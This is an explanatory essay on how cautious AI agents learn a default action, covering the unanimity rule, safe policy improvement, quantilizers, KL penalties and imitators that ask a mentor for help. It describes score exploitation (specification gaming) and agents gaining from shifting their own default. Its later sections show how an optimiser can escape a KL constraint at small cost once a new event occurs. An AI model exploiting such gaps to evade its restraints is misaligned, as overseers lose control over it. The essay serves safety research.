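# Letting an AI agent learn its own default action, and the incentives that creates

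## What a default action is, and three ways to set it

A default action is what a decision-maker does when it finds no sufficient reason to do anything else. An investor who cannot make sense of a new fund keeps her old one, and a hospital with thin data on a new dose stays with the dose its doctors already use. Economists call this the status quo. AI safety researchers took an interest in it because it suggests a way to build a cautious agent (a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of some score). Such an agent departs from familiar behaviour only when the case for doing so is clear.

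Such a program needs a default action. A designer can write it down, or the program can learn it from records of what people did or of what it did itself. Learning the default creates a problem that writing it down does not, because the program may change its future default by acting differently now, and may score better as a result.

A *policy* is a rule for acting that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A *model* is a description of how the world responds to actions. A policy's *expected value* under a given model is the average total reward it would earn, with each possible course of events weighted by its probability under that model. An agent with several models therefore has several expected values for each policy, and the ranking of policies may differ from model to model. Most of the literature also discounts future rewards, so that a reward far in the future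 counts for less than the same reward now.

The *plausible models* are the ones that the agent has not ruled out. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) build such a set from records of how often each action led to each result. They include every model whose probabilities and rewards are within an error margin of the estimates from those records, and they choose the margin so that the set contains the true environment with high probability.

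### The unanimity rule

The rule for acting on such a set comes from economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which had circulated as a discussion paper since 1986, took up Frank Knight's old distinction between risk, where one knows the probabilities, and uncertainty, where one does not. Standard decision theory assumes completeness: given any two gambles, a person either prefers one or counts them as equally good. Bewley dropped that assumption and kept essentially all the others, such as transitivity and the preference for more over less. He then proved that a person whose preferences fit the remaining axioms behaves as if she held a whole set Π of probability distributions, and that she prefers gamble *x* to gamble *y* exactly when

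$$E_\pi[x] > E_\pi[y] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi .$$

If Π has one member, this is ordinary expected-utility theory. As Π grows, more pairs of options become incomparable, because one distribution in the set favours the first option and another favours the second. Hill (2016) calls this the benchmark "unanimity multi-prior model".

A person facing two incomparable options still has to do something, and the theorem doesn't determine what. Bewley therefore added a separate assumption, inertia, under which there is a status quo and the person leaves it only for something she prefers. He argued that rationality is consistent with inertia but does not require it. The theorem also doesn't determine which option is the status quo. In Bewley's basic version, it is whatever the person was planning to do before the new option appeared.

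*Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) derives much the same rule, including its set of distributions, from axioms for people who favour whatever they already hold. It also covers a case that Bewley's version leaves open, in which several alternatives all beat the status quo. The decision-maker ranks those alternatives by a single score that rises with the expected value under each distribution.

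### One offer, two defaults

Suppose that a program waters a field and has two plausible models of the coming summer, one wet and one dry. A supplier offers it a new watering schedule. The expected harvests, in tonnes per hectare, are invented for the example:

| | Wet model | Dry model |
|---|---|---|
| Light watering | 5 | 3 |
| Heavy watering | 3 | 5 |
| New schedule | 6 | 4 |

A program whose default is light watering accepts the offer, since the new schedule wins by 6 to 5 under the wet model and by 4 to 3 under the dry one. The new schedule also wins under any blend of the two models, because a schedule's expected value under a blend is a weighted average of its expected values under each model. A program whose default is heavy watering refuses, because the new schedule wins by 6 to 3 under the wet model but loses by 4 to 5 under the dry one, and losing under one model is enough for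 the program to refuse.

The two programs have the same models, goal and offer. They choose differently only because some models rank the new schedule above heavy watering and others rank it below, and when the models' rankings differ, the default decides. The rankings of light and heavy watering also differ between models, so neither program would switch to the other's routine. By refusing the new schedule, the heavy-watering program loses three tonnes in a wet summer and avoids losing one in a dry summer.

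Other cautious rules do not depend on the starting point in this way. An agent that gave the two models equal weight would value the new schedule at 5 and each old routine at 4, so it would switch from either. An agent that ranked options by their worst case would also switch, because the worst case is 4 for the new schedule and 3 for each old routine. Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised this worst-case rule, and Bewley treats it as the main rival to his own. People, however, do seem to be influenced by their starting point. Ortoleva reports an experiment in which Roca and colleagues gave subjects a bet and then offered a swap. The subjects tended to keep a bet with unknown odds even when the alternative had known odds, although people who start without a bet usually avoid unknown odds.

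The default matters more when the plausible models differ more. Let *p* be the chance of a wet summer. The new schedule's advantage over heavy watering is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* exceeds one in four. If the program's records ruled out every value of *p* below 0.3, it would leave heavy watering too. Bewley makes the same point with prices. Someone who thinks the chance of an event lies between 0.3 and 0.6 will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens only for less than 0.3, and sell it only for more than 0.6. At any price in between, she keeps the ticket or cash she already has.

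The rule entered machine learning as a condition on whole policies. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a baseline policy, typically the one that a company or hospital already follows, and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed margin over it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \; \big( \rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_B,\xi) \big)$$

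Here ρ is expected value, ξ ranges over the set Ξ of plausible models, and π_B is the baseline. The baseline's margin over itself is zero, so the solution is never worse than the baseline under any plausible model. If no policy has a positive margin, the agent keeps the baseline.

Using the same ξ in both terms matters. An older test compares the new policy's value under its worst model with the baseline's value under its best one. In the table above, that test would reject the new schedule even against light watering, because the new schedule's worst value is 4 and light watering's best is 5. It would also reject light watering when compared with itself, because light watering's worst value is lower than its best.

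Petrik and colleagues also found that choosing randomly between policies can beat the baseline under every model, even when none of those policies does so alone. In their example, the baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2, so each ties with the baseline under one of the models. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between the alternatives earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which beats the baseline by 0.5 under both models.

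### Where the default comes from

The oldest approach is for a designer to fix the default action. *Arguing for Decisions* (2013) assumes an action called do-nothing that is always available. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that in games against other players, an agent that keeps rejecting its models of its opponents may resort to a minimax strategy, the one with the least bad worst case. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes using a uniform distribution, which gives every action the same probability, when the designer knows nothing about the task. The big advantage of a fixed default is that the agent cannot alter it, but the designer has to know in advance what is harmless in every situation. Doing nothing, for example, is a poor default for a car on a motorway.

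A second source is human behaviour. The person or trusted policy whose actions the agent learns from is the *demonstrator*. *Imitation* means learning to act as the demonstrator would, and an *imitator* is a model that predicts the demonstrator's next action. Simão and colleagues consider dialogue systems, drug tests and crop management, where people collect the data and nobody wrote down the policy they followed. They estimate that policy by counting how often people took each action in each situation. If a farmer watered heavily on 80 of 100 dry mornings, the default gives heavy watering a probability of 0.8 on dry mornings. For a situation that never occurs in the records, the estimate gives every action equal probability, so the default there is not based on the farmer's behaviour.

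The farm example had a single fallback action, whereas an imitator supplies a probability for each action. A *base distribution* is a set of such probabilities that the agent is told to stay close to, and "close" can mean several things. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) takes the base distribution from human demonstrations and studies an agent called a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 ranks the demonstrated actions by score and picks at random from the best tenth. With *q* = 1 it imitates the demonstrators, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes an optimiser that takes the best action anyone demonstrated. However high an action scores, the quantilizer never chooses it more than 1/*q* times as often as the demonstrators did.

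The other common yardstick is *KL divergence*, which averages, over the agent's own choices, the logarithm of the agent's probability for an action divided by the base distribution's probability for it. An agent that always takes an action to which the base gives one chance in a thousand has a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9. If the base gives the action no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. Designers either cap this quantity or subtract it from the agent's reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, wrote that all the cutting-edge language models of the time came from this recipe: developers train a purely predictive model first, then train it on rewards with a KL penalty for straying from it. (They would rather have an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.)

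These methods are less strict than the unanimity rule, which blocks any departure from the default unless every plausible model favours it. Under a KL penalty, an agent will still depart if it expects enough reward to outweigh the penalty. Much of the evidence on learned defaults concerns agents under these less strict methods, and it applies only partly to the unanimity rule.

The remaining way is to learn the default from the agent's own past behaviour. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, trained a default policy alongside the agent. The agent receives its reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the default, while the default learns by supervised learning to predict what the agent does. With the same information as the agent, the default would become a copy of it, so they hide some information from the default, such as the place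 a simulated walker is trying to reach. The default can still learn how to walk without knowing the destination. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) uses the word "habitual" for this type of policy.

Galashov and colleagues wanted faster learning and achieved it on a range of tasks. They point out that a default learned in this way favours no particular behaviour in advance, so it includes no outside judgement about what is safe. Bewley's status quo can work similarly over time, since under his basic version of inertia an option that a person accepts becomes the status quo against which she judges the next one.

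### Restraint, copying and movement

Three questions about a learned default are easy to confuse: whether it keeps the agent from actions the demonstrator would never take, what it copies from its data, including bad habits, and whether the agent gains from shifting it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a watering program that learns its default from a farmer who habitually overwaters could be tightly restrained by that default and gain nothing from shifting it, but still waste water every year.

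In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a learner has an *incentive* to do something when doing it can raise the learner's performance. The main example is a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. It has an incentive to drive them away whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. In the same sense, an agent has an *incentive to shift its default* when changing its later default would raise its score on its own objective.

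*Drift* is a change in the default that the agent causes without gaining from it. Suppose the watering program starts with light watering as its default and re-estimates the default every winter from its own last season. In spring it adopts the new schedule, because that schedule is better under both models. By the following spring, the new schedule is the default. The program changed its own default, but the prospect of a different default didn't affect its choice. It would have chosen the same schedule if its records were going to be discarded, whereas an agent acting on an incentive to shift its default would have chosen differently.

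Whether an agent can act on such an incentive depends partly on how far ahead it looks. A *myopic* agent ignores the effect of today's action on its later default, and a *foresighted* one counts it. Krueger and colleagues describe myopia as a way to hide an incentive from a learner, so that the gain still exists but the learner does not learn to pursue it. They caution that hiding or removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur by accident. Nor does an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences thereby gain an incentive to preserve them. A designer who makes the watering program myopic has dealt with the incentive but not the drift. To stop the drift, she would have to do something else, such as freezing the records from which the program estimates its default.

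## Theory: learning a default from human demonstrations

A designer who freezes the records of human behaviour still has to turn them into a default. The records leave out some situations and contain few or no examples of rare actions. Several theoretical constructions address these gaps and have proofs that bound either how much more often the agent does something dreadful than the demonstrator does, or how much less reward it earns.

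### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies something close to the unanimity rule to imitation. The agent keeps many models of the demonstrator. The probability that it takes a given action on its own is the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to that action. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator to choose. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed an environment that restarts. Cohen and colleagues assume no restarts and no separate training phase, so an early mistake could change everything that follows.

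The agent starts with a list of models, each of which gives a probability to every action after any history of events. The models have starting weights that add up to 1. The list can include every program that computes a policy in linear time, with shorter programs given more weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. It skips this step for its own actions, so it never treats its own behaviour as evidence about the demonstrator, although its behaviour still affects which situations it asks about.

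A number α between 0 and 1 decides which models count as leading ones. The agent ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose that four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and that α is 0.05. The third model stays, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. The fourth drops out, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The three remaining models give these probabilities to three actions:

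| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent takes A with probability 0.6, takes B and C with probability 0.1 each, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. A smaller α makes it more careful. If α were 0.001, the fourth model would stay in. If that model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the minimum probability for each action would be 0.1, and the agent would ask 70% of the time.

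If the true model is among the leading ones, the agent's own probability of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. The action can still be slightly more likely overall, because the demonstrator may take it when the agent asks. Suppose model 1 is the true one. The agent takes C itself with probability 0.1. It asks with probability 0.2, and the demonstrator then picks C with probability 0.1. C therefore happens with probability 0.12, compared with 0.1 if the demonstrator acted alone. In general, an action is at most one plus the probability of asking times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator acted alone.

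Over many steps these factors multiply, so a lifetime guarantee depends on the agent asking less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Let θ_t be the chance of asking at step *t*, |A| the number of actions, and *w* the starting weight of the true model. Then

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

An infinite sum of probabilities is finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the chance of asking falls towards zero, though the agent may never stop asking completely. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. As long as it does, the agent's probabilities converge on the demonstrator's.

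The most important theorem for safety is that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the agent in charge, provided the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The theorem holds however bad the event is, whereas most earlier guarantees limit an average loss and need a cap on how bad an event can be.

The theorem's numerical guarantee is much weaker than its wording suggests. In a small problem with two actions, 1,000 steps, α = 0.01 and a starting weight of 0.1 for the true model, its limit on an event's probability drops below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability less than about e^(−80,000). The theorem doesn't constrain likelier events. It proves that an imitator of this kind can exist in a world without restarts, which nobody had proved before, but it doesn't show that any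 particular imitator is safe.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a toy example, in which the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she sends a colleague yes-or-no answers to four questions: whether it should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes, and good photo opportunities. She says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or one, depending on the client and the question, and the agent has to learn these twelve probabilities. There are therefore 3¹², or about half a million, possible demonstrators. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

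With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. A client wants a restaurant in three of every eight steps, so the agent asked on about 4% of requests. In a snapshot taken after 1,000 steps, the leading models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of answers for the second client, and the agent cautiously used the lowest, 0.11.

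This result is far better than the theorem guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is about 10⁵⁰ for this problem, while the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The run was also easy, because the true demonstrator was on the agent's list by construction and her habits never changed.

That first condition is the main weakness, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because a real person will never match a computational model exactly. They think a close match would probably be enough but leave the proof to others. They also give no general advice on setting α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below the true model's unknown starting weight. Letting the demonstrator act alone at first usually helps. For example, if half the models confidently expect the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles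 the true model's weight. This initial period helps little if each wrong model differs from the true model at only one moment.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study how systems such as language models can learn to answer questions from expert answers. The usual guarantees require the expert's policy to belong to a small known class, which for maths problems would mean modelling how particular students write out their solutions. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for what counts as a good answer belongs to a small class. They prove that their learner then does nearly as well as the expert, while ordinary training to predict the expert's answers can fail.

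Their learner doesn't try to match how often the expert gives each answer, which they point out would be impossible under their assumption. It might therefore answer questions well and still be useless as a base distribution, because a base distribution needs roughly correct probabilities to restrain an agent.

### An agent that pursues reward and has a mentor

Planning around a set of leading models came from an earlier agent that pursues reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give this agent a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent keeps weighted models of the world and of the mentor. It collects the most probable world models until their combined weight passes a threshold β, such as 0.95, then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across that set is highest.

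At each step the agent also decides whether to let the mentor choose the action. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

The farm example from earlier shows how this differs from the unanimity rule, under which the heavy-watering program refused the new schedule. The agent measures value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the harvests are divided by ten. The new schedule is then worth 0.6 under the wet model and 0.4 under the dry one, and heavy watering is worth 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose that the mentor always waters heavily, that the two models have equal weight, and that the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, which is one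 of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions. The new schedule has a worst case of 0.4. If the agent draws the wet model, the mentor would earn 0.3, so the agent goes ahead. If it draws the dry model, the mentor would earn 0.5, so the agent defers only when the margin is below 0.1, which happens one time in twenty. Overall, it defers on one decision in forty and otherwise adopts the new schedule.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They give no convergence rate for either result. An agent in an unrestricted environment may fall into a trap it can't escape, which makes the usual finite bounds on lost reward impossible.

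The safety guarantee covers events that have never happened. For any such event, there is a possible world model that matches the real world until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, this model predicts the same observations as the true model, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's set includes this model. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes a first occurrence is at most (1 − β)/(*c* · *w*), where *w* is the true model's starting weight. If *c* · *w* is one in a million and the designer will accept a failure probability of one in a thousand, β has to be at least 0.999999999.

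The main attraction of this result is that the designer never has to describe the event. The agent's models must be able to detect it, meaning that a program of limited complexity could tell whether it had occurred. The result also doesn't depend on the mentor noticing danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who watches and intervenes might not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never have taken those actions herself.

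It follows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. How often it takes the mentor's other actions is a different matter. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and the agent earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. However close β is to 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. They had wondered whether enough pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor, and the example rules that out. (They don't mind much, since heads is plainly better.)

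Another corollary is that, with the same high probability, the agent can't benefit from causing an unprecedented event, because its worst-case value afterwards is zero. By that argument, it would gain nothing from a first, detectable act of tampering with the mentor. The argument doesn't cover influence that the agent exerts through ordinary actions it has taken many times before. The construction is also idealised. Cohen and Hutter present no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this type, and their algorithm is workable only when the set of models is very simple.

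### Quantilizers and what they cost

A quantilizer needs only a score and a base distribution, which here comes from human behaviour. It doesn't need a set of world models or someone to ask.

Suppose a farmer uses her usual method with probability 0.85, a second method with probability 0.13 and a third with probability 0.02, and the score ranks the third method best and the usual one worst. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes the best tenth of this distribution, which contains all of the third method's probability and 0.08 of the second's. Dividing by 0.1 gives the third method a probability of 0.2 and the second a probability of 0.8. No action's probability can exceed its base probability divided by *q*, which gives a bound on harm.

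Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does and the score leaves out. Write *D* for the base distribution and *Q* for the quantilizer's. If *c* is never negative, then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c].$$

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does, on average, at most ten times as much hidden harm as the humans it samples from. With *q* = 0.01, the limit is a hundred times as much. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

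Taylor also proved that no other method gets a better score under the same restriction. Carey explains why in the forum post *When to use quantilization*. If an agent can multiply the base probability of any action by at most a fixed factor, it scores best by applying the full factor to the top-scoring actions and giving the rest zero probability. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks this theorem is the important part of the work, since KL penalties already keep language models close to a base policy.

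The KL penalty restrains rare disasters less tightly than a quantilizer does. If the base gives an action a one-in-a-million chance, an agent that takes it 10% of the time and otherwise follows the base has a KL divergence of only about 1.06. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can have a divergence as high as log 10, about 2.3, but its chance of taking that action is at most one in 100,000. Because KL divergence is an average, capping it does not cap how much more likely the agent makes any single action.

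#### When the base is wrong

All of this assumes that the agent has the true human probabilities. In practice it has an imitator's estimate of them, and the factor of 1/*q* magnifies any error. Suppose *q* is 0.01 and humans would take some disastrous action once in a million decisions. With the true probabilities, the quantilizer takes that action at most once in 10,000 decisions. If the imitator's estimate is one in a thousand, the limit rises to one in ten. The quantilizer reaches that limit if the disastrous action has the highest score, because the action then makes up a tenth of the top hundredth of the distribution, from which the quantilizer samples.

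Records alone rarely catch such an error. About 3,000 decisions without a disaster are enough to rule out a rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. Taking the minimum over the leading models, as the conservative imitator does, would help, because the estimate can't exceed the true probability while the true model is among them. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models instead, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 that this makes it a weak restraint in unfamiliar situations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same worry in general terms, asking where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone could estimate its expected cost. Lowering *q* also seems to improve performance until the point of failure, which may come suddenly.

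Some quantilizers use a uniform base instead of a human one. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. This works well if only a small share of states give false reward readings. With one false reading among 100 states, the agent would choose at random among those with an observed reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. But a uniform base contains no human judgement about what to avoid, and an agent can't visit every state safely if some of them are disasters. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, lists quantilization with a uniform base among the decision rules that tend to seek power under most goals.

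#### When the harm is not simply a cost

The derivation above also requires the hidden part of the reward to be a pure cost. Carey considers the case where the score leaves out benefits too. Suppose that nine in ten of the farmer's actions do the soil a hidden good of 1, and the remaining tenth do a hidden harm of 9. The average is zero, so her behaviour looks harmless. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may choose only from the harmful tenth and do a harm of 9 every time. If hidden benefits have a limit, a guarantee still holds but weakens as the limit rises. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either plain imitation or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

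Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximise the score exploited it, and the quantilizers did better than that agent.

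The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the car task and on pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines. It did outperform the score-maximising agent, but it beat the imitator on only one of the three tasks. The sample was also small, with five runs per setting.

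#### Many decisions, and building one

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One danger is that an agent quantilizing each of ten decisions separately with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as a human would. Quantilizing once, over whole plans, limits the factor to 10, but it requires a base distribution over plans, which is much harder to estimate from records.

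A quantilizer might also not remain one. According to MIRI's summary, it may avoid building a maximiser to do its work, provided that such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* is more doubtful, because a quantilizer that improves itself or builds new agents has no special reason to preserve its own method of choosing actions.

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

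As a rough substitute, the commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing several actions from a safe base policy and keeping the one with the best score. This has a similar guarantee, because the chance that a given action appears among *N* draws is at most *N* times its base probability. Keeping the best of ten therefore does at most ten times the hidden harm of the base policy. Developers can do this with any model they can sample from, but it doesn't correct errors in the base policy.

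### Safe policy improvement

Quantilizers guard against a misleading score, while safe policy improvement assumes the score is correct and guards against mistaken beliefs about how the world works. It follows Petrik and colleagues in applying the unanimity rule to whole policies. If the set of plausible models contains the true world with 95% probability, the replacement is at least as good as the baseline with at least 95% probability. The designer doesn't need to know which model is true but does need to know the baseline. A written company procedure meets that requirement, but a baseline drawn from a farmer's habits is itself an estimate.

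Suppose the farmer waters heavily on 85% of dry mornings, but did so on 80 of the 100 dry mornings on record. Under the dry model, heavy watering is worth 5 tonnes and light watering 3, so her real policy is worth 4.7 tonnes and the estimated one 4.6. A new policy worth 4.65 would pass the test and still be worse than the farmer's. The typical error in the estimated frequency of heavy watering is about 0.04 with 100 records and about 0.004 with 10,000, so in common situations the problem shrinks as records accumulate. The error also isn't multiplied by 1/*q*, as it is with a quantilizer.

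Simão and colleagues prove a guarantee relative to the farmer's real policy, even though their algorithm uses only the estimate. Where the records contain too few examples of an action, the algorithm copies the estimated baseline, and it optimises only over the other actions. In their experiments, it did nearly as well with an estimated baseline as with the true one.

In situations missing from the records, the plausible models have little evidence to bring them into agreement, so the agent will often fall back on a uniform default, which gives every action the same probability. On the farm's first flooded morning, that default is as likely to open the sluices as to close them. A designer could replace it with a request for help, as in the conservative imitator, if someone is available to answer.

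The guarantee also covers only the recorded reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines an agent's performance as detrimental when it is worse than what would have happened with no agent, judged by what the designer really wants. If the farmer would otherwise have carried on as before, a safely improved policy is unlikely to be detrimental in this sense, as long as the harvest figures capture everything she cares about. But if they leave out damage to the soil, a policy can earn more recorded reward than hers under every plausible model and still leave her worse off.

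## Theory: how little a learned default constrains an optimiser in new situations

When the recorded reward omits something that matters, an agent that maximises the reward has only its default to hold it back. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues study an agent whose default comes from a Bayesian imitator, with a limit on the agent's KL divergence from that default. They prove that this constraint works badly once something happens that has never happened before, because the agent can then get almost as much reward as it would with no default, for only a small, one-time increase in KL divergence.

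In this set-up, trusted people choose the first actions and the agent chooses the rest. The designer needs to trust these people only to avoid the particular outcomes she worries about. The imitator's models are all the programs that assign probabilities to the next action. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for more, and the imitator takes the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The budget limits the agent's total divergence from the imitator over its whole life, under whichever course of events makes that divergence largest. In effect, it caps the evidence an onlooker could expect to collect that the agent, and not the imitator, was choosing the actions.

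### A habit that the records can't rule out

Suppose the farmer's records cover thousands of mornings without a flood. Model A describes her habits and gives a 1% chance that she opens every sluice on a flooded morning. Model B makes the same predictions as A on dry mornings but predicts that she opens every sluice on every flooded morning. B takes ten more bits to write down, so it starts with 1/1,024 of A's weight. Because the records cover only dry mornings, they can't change the ratio between the two weights, however many there are.

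Then the first flood comes, and the agent opens every sluice each morning because its score happens to reward that:

| Flooded morning | Imitator's probability of opening every sluice | Cost to the agent, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The agent uses fewer bits each morning because the imitator's predictions depend on the whole history, including the agent's actions. Each opening raises the weight of model B, so the total is about ten bits however long the flood lasts. If the imitator's weights stayed fixed regardless of the agent's actions, the agent would use 6.5 bits each morning, or about 650 over a hundred flooded mornings.

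### The proof

Theorem 1 extends this to any event and to a policy that is nearly the best possible. Let *E* be an event that has never happened, and let π* be a policy whose expected score is close to the maximum, judged by the agent's own beliefs about the world. For each model ν on the imitator's list, the list also contains a copy that behaves exactly like ν until *E* happens and follows π* afterwards. The copy's program is at most Δ bits longer than ν's, so the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of ν's weight. Until *E* happens, the two give the same probability to every action, and the ratio stays where it was. The weights of all the models add up to 1, so the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total. After *E*, every copy predicts π*. Writing ξ for the imitator, it follows that for every sequence of actions from then on

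$$\xi(a_t \ldots a_m) \;\ge\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a_t \ldots a_m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2 \frac{\pi^*(a_t \ldots a_m)}{\xi(a_t \ldots a_m)} \;\le\; \Delta .$$

The KL divergence is an average of that logarithm, so it can't exceed Δ bits. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 without stating the unit, but the inequality gives the bound in bits directly.) One bit is about 0.693 nats, so if the copies need 30 extra bits, the agent's total KL divergence over the rest of its life is at most 30 bits, or about 20.8 nats. Over a million actions, that is at most about 0.00002 nats per action, which a designer who watched only the average would barely notice.

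The extra length Δ has four parts. The first is a constant that covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The second is the description of the score, which is very short if the score is a sum of rewards. The third is the description of *E*. The fourth is a target expected score, which the copy needs because it has to find π* by searching through policies until one beats the target. The search can only compute scores multiplied by the probability of the history so far, so the program stores the target multiplied by that probability too.

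Cohen and colleagues find the length of this last number hard to interpret, but it can be roughly estimated. If the history had a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), writing down the exponent would take about 20 bits plus some overhead. Ten more bits would bring the policy within about a thousandth of the best score. So Δ may be well above 30 for an agent with a long history, though it is still incurred only once.

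The same arithmetic suggests that the imitator is fairly harmless when it acts alone. If Δ is 30, the copies may hold only about a billionth of the weight, so someone who samples actions from the imitator would almost never see their effect. The danger comes from an optimiser that searches for those actions and accepts the penalty for making them certain. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

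It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real systems. A neural network is not Solomonoff induction, and it might not keep some probability on every simple habit that its data fail to rule out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failures are a warning about systems that come closer to it. Their experiment with a language model supports some steps of the argument, but not the step from near-optimal to simple. In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter doubted that imitation would generalise worse than reward, arguing that if the agent can infer from past rewards what will earn reward in a new situation, it can probably infer from past behaviour what normal behaviour there looks like. Another replied that reward does generalise further, since people can reward a cure for malaria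 without knowing how to find one.

### Why more demonstrations barely help

The limit on the agent's cost doesn't depend directly on the number of demonstrations. Longer records help only by using up the simple events, so that the next new event takes more bits to describe and Δ rises.

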